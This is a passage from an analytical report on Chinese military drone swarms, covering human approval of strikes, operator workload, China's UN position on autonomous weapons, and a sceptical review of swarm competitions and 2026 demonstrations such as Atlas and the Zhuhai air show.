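As a first step, they prefer to keep a person involved but move control from the ground station to a crewed aircraft near the drones, which shortens the link. They distinguish three arrangements: the drone supports the pilot, the pilot helps the drone decide, or the two decide as equals. In one foreign design they review, the machine takes on more or less of the work depending on how busy the crew are.

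Speed matters most in defence. A missile travelling at 600 metres a second and detected six kilometres away arrives in ten seconds, too soon for an officer who needs 15 seconds to study the picture. The argument from speed is weaker for an attack on a parked radar truck, where another minute of checking may do no harm, although the truck might drive away in that time. Yuan Weilin and colleagues (2026), most of them from the PLA's Information Support Force or its engineering university, make a more general argument in *Research on key technologies and development trends of manned/unmanned cooperative systems*. They write that human thinking and physical strength alone increasingly struggle with fast, intense and complex operations. They propose cooperation between people and machines, which is more modest than removing people from decisions to attack.

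The number of drones in a swarm creates a separate problem. Lü and colleagues note that some drones still need two or more operators each. If a single operator supervised 60 armed drones, and each found one possible target every ten minutes, the operator would receive six strike requests a minute and have ten seconds for each, with no breaks. Engineers can reduce the load by letting the swarm handle its own flying and search. *Research on autonomous decision method of multi unmanned system* describes a behaviour tree for this purpose. The operator could then concentrate on strike decisions, but the number of requests would stay the same.

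### Why keep human approval

A swarm may attack the wrong thing even if it scores well on CICC's formulas. Suppose ten of the 1,000 vehicles in a district are radar trucks, and the swarm finds all ten but also mistakes 20 ordinary vehicles for radars. Its accuracy under 02007 is 0.98, because it has classified 980 of the 1,000 correctly, but 20 of the 30 vehicles on its target list are ordinary vehicles.

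CICC's example threshold of 0.8, applied to threat assessments, would let a system enter combat even if one in five of its assessments were wrong. This may be tolerable if an officer reviews the results, but it is a poor basis for letting the machine fire on its own.

Lü and colleagues describe drones as precise and consistent but poor at understanding what they detect, and far less intelligent than crewed aircraft. They regard ensuring that algorithms make safe decisions as an unsolved problem, and find very little research on how mixed teams should handle unexpected events. A farmer running towards the truck would be one such event.

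The same researchers point out that people tire and differ in their judgement. Human approval therefore does not guarantee a good decision, particularly when the officer has ten seconds for each target. Approval helps only if the officer has enough time, sees evidence beyond the machine's label, and can refuse without having to justify the delay.

The other difficulty is deciding who is responsible. If drone 5 hits the farmhouse, it might be the officer who gave the order, the technician who loaded the permission or the engineer who trained the classifier. The planning standard requires a log of each switch into a safe mode that records the cause, time and craft and can be traced for at least 30 days after the mission. It has no matching requirement to record who authorised an attack. An approval step would at least identify a person who knew about the particular target and accepted the risk.

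A local success can also widen a war. Wang and Yan's target list includes command centres and air-defence sites, and an enemy that lost these might expect a much larger attack. A swarm that ranks targets by their importance in the enemy's network would tend to put them near the top. An officer can hold back a strike for political reasons that are not in the software, but only if told about the target beforehand.

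### China's position at the United Nations

China distinguished between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" autonomous weapons in a 2022 working paper for the UN expert group on such weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The 2022 wording may therefore no longer be China's latest.

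In that paper, an unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics. It is lethal. It operates without human intervention or control throughout the task. Nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills regardless of the conditions, setting or target. It learns from its surroundings in ways that extend its abilities beyond what people expected. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it remains under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the laws of war.

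If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, a swarm built to CICC's standards almost certainly would not. It could be lethal, since its payload could include weapons. CICC also wants it to improve its task rules automatically using data from past missions, a modest version of the learning that China describes. But people set the mission, operators have a takeover channel, and the system distinguishes between targets.

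The swarm that Wang and Yan propose would probably fall outside China's definition too. It selects particular military targets and works within a wider command system, so it does not kill indiscriminately, even if nobody approves the individual strikes. The definition is narrow enough to exclude many weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval.

Drone 5 fits neither category well. It fails China's test for an acceptable weapon because nobody can suspend it while it is behind the ridge. It does not count as unacceptable either, because it follows a person's earlier instructions and attacks only what it identifies as a radar.

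## What swarm competitions and demonstrations have shown

A hundred drones can take off together, change from a line to a ring and dive on a truck just by following flight paths and a target position that engineers loaded beforehand. A demonstration is much better evidence of a working swarm if somebody moves the truck after take-off and the drones still find it.

A swarm flight is easier to judge if readers know how many craft flew, which actions people had scripted, which the craft chose themselves, whether anyone jammed their links, what the operator did, and who reported it. Most accounts of Chinese swarms come from the maker, the organiser or state media, which have little reason to publicise a failure.

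### Contests with a CICC role

CICC organises the International Unmanned System Swarm Technology Competition (IUSC) jointly with Beihang University, two other universities and the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics, according to *9th International UAV Grand Prix* (Lu, 2024), a Beihang report. The society's chair opened the 2024 contest on 20 July. Zhao Guohong of CICC also spoke there, and hoped for breakthroughs that were "truly capability-oriented and application-oriented".

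CICC's part in the 2023 contest is less clear. In Universiti Sains Malaysia's *We Secured the Fifth Place at International Unmanned System Swarm Technology Competition* (2023), the university's team thanked only the aeronautics society and Beihang as main organisers.

The 2023 task was an earthquake rescue staged indoors. Drones had to avoid obstacles, assemble and search the ground together, using software the teams had written. Lu (2023), in *International Unmanned System Swarm Technology Competition (IUSC) COLLECTIVE INTELLIGENCE 2023 opens*, counted 14 teams, while the Malaysians counted 18 finalists. At the same event, Beihang opened a laboratory with a motion-capture system, which tracks drones with external sensors. Such a system is useful for measuring flights, but it can also give drones their exact positions. If the competitors' drones received this information, they did not have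 to work out their own location, which is one of the hardest parts of searching a collapsed building.

The Malaysian team placed fifth and won 10,000 yuan without completing all the tasks. The field included Beihang and a well-known drone laboratory from Zhejiang University, so this result suggests that the competition was hard even for good engineers.

In 2024, 56 teams applied and 24 competed on site for prizes totaling more than 700,000 yuan. The applicants included the navy's aviation university and institutes of the state aircraft maker AVIC. Two members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering picked the course layout at random on the spot, so teams could not load a route for a known course. Few military demonstrations have a published safeguard this good. Lu's report covers the opening and gives no results.

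The outdoor part of the 2024 contest was much less autonomous than its title suggests. In the "swarm interception" event, three people fly three racing drones by hand, each using the view from the drone's camera, according to the organising committee's rules, *栾城杯“智领群蜂2024”国际无人蜂群技术大赛室外赛规则* (2024). They can talk to one another, and a fourth person may watch the whole field and direct them. They have three minutes to bring down a small fixed-wing drone, or cut off one of its streamers, before it gets above them.

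A successful interception scores

1000 × (1 + (180 − t)/60) − 300 × N

where t is the time in seconds and N is the number of the team's own drones that crash. An interception after 60 seconds with no crashes is worth 3,000 points. Each second costs about 17 points, so a team gains by losing a drone if this saves more than 18 seconds. Nothing in the formula rewards autonomy, and with a pilot for each drone this is not a swarm in the engineering sense.

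The same rules cover an indoor drone fight in a space ten metres square. They allow software to help with automatic fighting, but contestants still steer the drones. The organisers openly value the event as entertainment.

CICC also runs the National Wargaming Competition, which began in 2017. By 2023 it had drawn nearly 100,000 entries from hundreds of military and civilian institutions, according to Beijing Institute of Technology's notice, *关于组织2023年第七届全国兵棋推演大赛“北理杯”京津分赛区比赛通知* (2023). One of its aims is to speed up the use of artificial intelligence in military command systems. Because the battles are simulated on computers, the competition doesn't test whether real drones can keep their radio links or avoid trees.

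### Other contests

The swarm event at the 2023 World Robot Contest combined simulation with real vehicles. The contest's task description (世界机器人大赛, 2023) lists seven simulated tasks, including regrouping after obstacles, changing formation to cross a bridge, and an "autonomous strike". The best eight of the teams that completed at least four tasks could then each command five ground vehicles and ten drones in a mock urban area of five kilometres by two.

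In that second stage, though, the two sides fought in the simulator while the real craft reproduced their moves. This tests whether vehicles can follow the software's commands, but it is weaker evidence that the software would make good decisions with a muddy camera or a bad radio link. The top four teams could also win research projects worth up to 3 million yuan each, more than ten times the most research money available in a grant from CICC's university fund.

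The second national youth contest for unmanned systems, in September 2026, was larger, with 339 teams and 1,584 students, according to Lü Xiaobo, Wang Xiaokang and Zhang Xin's *PLA Daily* article *“智”汇青春 “志”铸国防* (2026). They report that the three main events put more weight on autonomy than the year before, and quote Yin Chunling, an official of the China Ordnance Society, who wanted to move from human control towards "intelligent control". In the article's opening scene, however, a drone team identifies a target and a student still uses a joystick to drive a ground vehicle against it.

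The official rules, *第二届全国青少年智能无人系统应用大赛规程* (2026), name the aeronautics and ordnance societies as organisers and do not list CICC. They score the air-and-ground fight on hits and time, so a team with a skilled joystick driver could beat one with clever software.

A student task set by the 29th Research Institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) is closer to the lost-link problem in CICC's standards. In *拒止环境下微型无人机集群搜索研究* (2024), the institute asked students to design a swarm of tiny drones that could search an area where jamming might cut off both satellite navigation and communications. It described such drones as heavily exposed to interference and hoped for new methods, so it presumably did not consider the problem solved.

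### From CETC's early flights to Atlas

CETC flew 67 small fixed-wing drones in November 2016 and 119 in June 2017. Kania reports in China Brief that the 2016 group coordinated autonomously over a network with no central node. The footage of a swarm finding and destroying a missile launcher was computer-generated. Kania also notes that these Chinese tests seemed to follow American ones, with more drones each time.

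Kania used patents and published research to identify who was working on swarms, which pointed to CETC, a missile maker's drone institute and several universities. Patents are useful for this because they name the applicant and describe a method. But a count of public patents can overstate what works, since an inventor can patent a way for drones to regroup after losses without ever flying it under fire. It can also miss some of the most important military research, because China keeps its national-defence patents secret.

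By August 2023, the claims had shifted from the number of drones to the swarm's resilience. Global Times' *PLA unveils 'self-repairing' drone swarm, interactive AR tech* (2023) reported a swarm that could repair itself, which in this field normally means that the remaining drones reorganize their network and redistribute tasks after some are lost.

In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a larger test, which DroneXL (2026) attributes to the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. 3DTested quotes the broadcaster as saying that one person can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. The drones can reportedly keep cooperating after they lose contact with the operator.

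"Control" must be meant loosely here. The operator of 60 armed drones in the earlier example had ten seconds for each strike request. With 200 drones, the time falls to three seconds, so one person could set the mission and watch for trouble but could not review the targets properly.

Drones that keep cooperating after losing contact with their operator may not be able to do so if an enemy jams the links between them. A jammer can cut the link to the operator and leave the links within the swarm intact, because a drone may be ten kilometres from its operator and only 100 metres from its neighbour. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so in open air, with equal transmitters, the neighbour's signal arrives 10,000 times stronger. A test team can also produce a "lost link" by switching off the ground station, which doesn't affect the links between drones.

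DroneXL presents the test as a product of a national pipeline that includes the youth contest. The test and the contest clearly serve related aims, but that doesn't establish that the swarm used any student's design.

Atlas looks more like a product. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that the military channel of the state broadcaster CCTV gave the first full demonstration of the system on 25 March 2026. Atlas consists of the Swarm-2, which launches the drones, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Each Swarm-2 carries 48 fixed-wing drones, and a command vehicle can control up to 96 (EurAsian Times, 2026), enough for two full launchers.

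Different drones can carry cameras, weapons or radio relays, so some members of a group could search for a target and attack it while others relayed their messages. An earlier version of the launcher appeared at the Zhuhai air show in 2021. The Swarm-2 followed in 2024, with a reported top speed of 100 kilometres an hour and more than an hour's endurance.

The figure of 96 is the drone capacity of a command vehicle. If four people worked in the vehicle, each would be responsible for 24 drones. Liang does not report how many drones flew, how much of the flight was scripted, or whether anyone tried to jam the drones. The claim that the drones coordinate autonomously comes from Wang Yunfei, a military commentator whom Liang quotes. The launcher, command post and support equipment do suggest that the designers intended the system for field use, not just laboratory tests.

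### The Zhuhai air show of 2026

The Zhuhai air show opened on 7 December 2026. It is China's largest arms fair and a particularly good place to see export models (Zhao, *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, 2026). The air force held a seminar alongside the show for representatives of more than 30 foreign air forces, where companies presented products and discussed swarm control (Zhu Boyan and Liu Dan, *中国空军举办无人智能主题研讨交流*, *PLA Daily*, 2026). Exhibitors want to impress customers, and a weapon on sale abroad may never enter PLA service.

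The boldest claim was about a tracked, uncrewed launcher that carries dozens of light loitering munitions, small drones with warheads that circle over an area before attacking. Diao Wei (刁炜, 2026), in *采用新能源动力、可联网智能作战，细看航展“无人军团”*, reports that the vehicle can fire them in quick succession, like rockets, and that they then search for and attack targets on their own within a range of more than ten kilometres.

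If the description is accurate, a person decides where and when to fire, and the munition selects the target. But Diao does not describe the munitions exchanging information, and without that they would be autonomous weapons but not a swarm. If 20 of them each select the nearest truck, for example, they may all hit the same one.

Another exhibit consisted of two uncrewed all-terrain vehicles, each carrying 16 small attack drones with anti-armour warheads. CCTV's website (央视网, 2026), in *“肚子里”藏16架无人机！珠海航展这台无人战车威力太强*, called this a vehicle with a swarm but described the drones as remotely operated, the opposite combination to the previous exhibit. A buyer worried about machines choosing targets would learn more from how each weapon selects its target than from whether it is called a swarm.

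Diao describes a third vehicle, with eight small wheels and three boxes of multi-rotor drones. During the demonstration one box opened to reveal the drones inside, which shows that the designers had at least solved the storage problem. An observer thought that the vehicle's five antennas might be for steering it, controlling the drones and sending back data.

The display with the most machines was an "unmanned autonomous platoon". Zheng Tianran (郑天然, 2026) reports in *无人装备成为中国航展“明星展品”* that a dozen or so people, using in-vehicle consoles and vision-enhancing glasses, could control more than a hundred air and ground machines. That is roughly eight machines each, far fewer than the 200 per person claimed in January. The lower figure may be more realistic for a mixed air and ground force, because a four-legged robot can get stuck in a ditch that a drone would fly over.

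Zheng also describes robot "wolves" working in groups of three, and a prototype humanoid soldier that could act as their temporary commander. As commander, the humanoid may do little more than pass on tasks, and Zheng reports no test of its judgement.

At Airshow China 2024, one exhibitor's Hongshan mission management system focused on coordinated drone flights. The upgraded version for the 2026 show was meant to connect drones with ground vehicles and boats, according to Liang (2026), in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*. This is harder than coordinating drones alone, because a boat and a drone move at different speeds, detect different things and may lose their links for different reasons.

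### CETC's five abilities

CETC itself has warned against judging a swarm by its size. In an article of 6 September 2026, its Intelligent Technology Research Institute argued that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being useful in combat. It proposed five abilities to check instead, which Liang summarises along with the progress and remaining gaps in each:

| Ability | Progress that CETC reports | Gap that CETC admits |
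|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of similar drones recover from losses, broken links and interference | Mixed swarms under heavy jamming |
| Situational awareness | Drones combine data to screen targets and recognise camouflage | Small targets in cluttered surroundings |
| Planning and decisions | Large fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan paths and share out tasks | New tactics against an opponent who adapts |
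| Carrying out missions | Quick deployment, then reconnaissance, strike and damage assessment | Coordination across air, land and sea, and between services |
| Learning | Swarms improve through trial and error and practice against opponents | Full learning by themselves during operations |

The middle column deserves some scepticism because CETC builds swarms and Liang's summary of its progress includes no test data. The admissions in the last column are easier to believe because they don't help CETC sell its products. The published demonstrations also provide the least information about jamming and opponents who adapt.

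Given the admitted gaps, the mixed forces at Zhuhai look more like a goal than an established ability. Three months before the show, CETC wrote that mixed swarms would gradually become viable after breakthroughs in algorithms, coordination and networking. CETC considers swarms of similar drones mature, but a swarm of identical drones would not qualify for CICC's standard test.

CETC also complained of duplicated projects and hype, and called for common standards and interfaces so that different systems could work together. CICC had issued its voluntary standards almost a year earlier, so either they had not been widely adopted or CETC thought the industry needed something more detailed.

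Liang reports that in July 2026 Chinese meteorologists used drone swarms to observe Typhoon Noul throughout its landfall. This civilian operation tested the swarms in real conditions that nobody could script in detail, but not against an opponent that learns how the drones behave, as an air-defence unit does.

### Evidence from PLA exercises

In their April 2025 study, Chen and Stewart found that the PLA had used swarms for reconnaissance in exercises, but they found no public evidence that any swarm prototype was fully operational. The 2026 demonstrations weaken the second finding somewhat but do not overturn it. Atlas has the vehicles a field unit would need, but Liang names no unit that has received it. An operational system also needs trained crews, spare parts and a place in a unit's plans, and a television demonstration cannot show that these exist.

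American analyses since then support a cautious reading. CNA concluded from Chinese writings that the PLA was testing swarm technology for a possible invasion of Taiwan, which is evidence of trials and of an intended use. The US Army's *China's UAS Revolution Advances From Prototype to Practical Application* (T2COM, 2025) describes training in which PLA helicopters flew below radar coverage and locked on to a target using data relayed by a drone. This is a practical military use, but it needs only one drone, not a swarm.

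The PLA's first force-wide contest for small drones, held in Shijiazhuang in June 2026, gives a rare view of ordinary units. Two departments of the Central Military Commission ran it, and 69 teams took part. Li Guoli and Xie Ben (李国利, 解犇, 2026) report in *“蜂影2026”全军首届小微无人机创新运用挑战赛开赛* that the teams had to assemble and adjust drones against the clock, repair them, fly them past low obstacles, and use the drones together in a network.

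The networking part could include real swarm behaviour or only several pilots sharing video. The emphasis on assembly, repair and careful flying suggests that the organisers still wanted to improve basic skills across the force. Some units may be far more skilled, and the PLA could have swarms it has not shown. Even so, a unit would get little use from a 48-drone launcher if it could not keep that many drones in working order.
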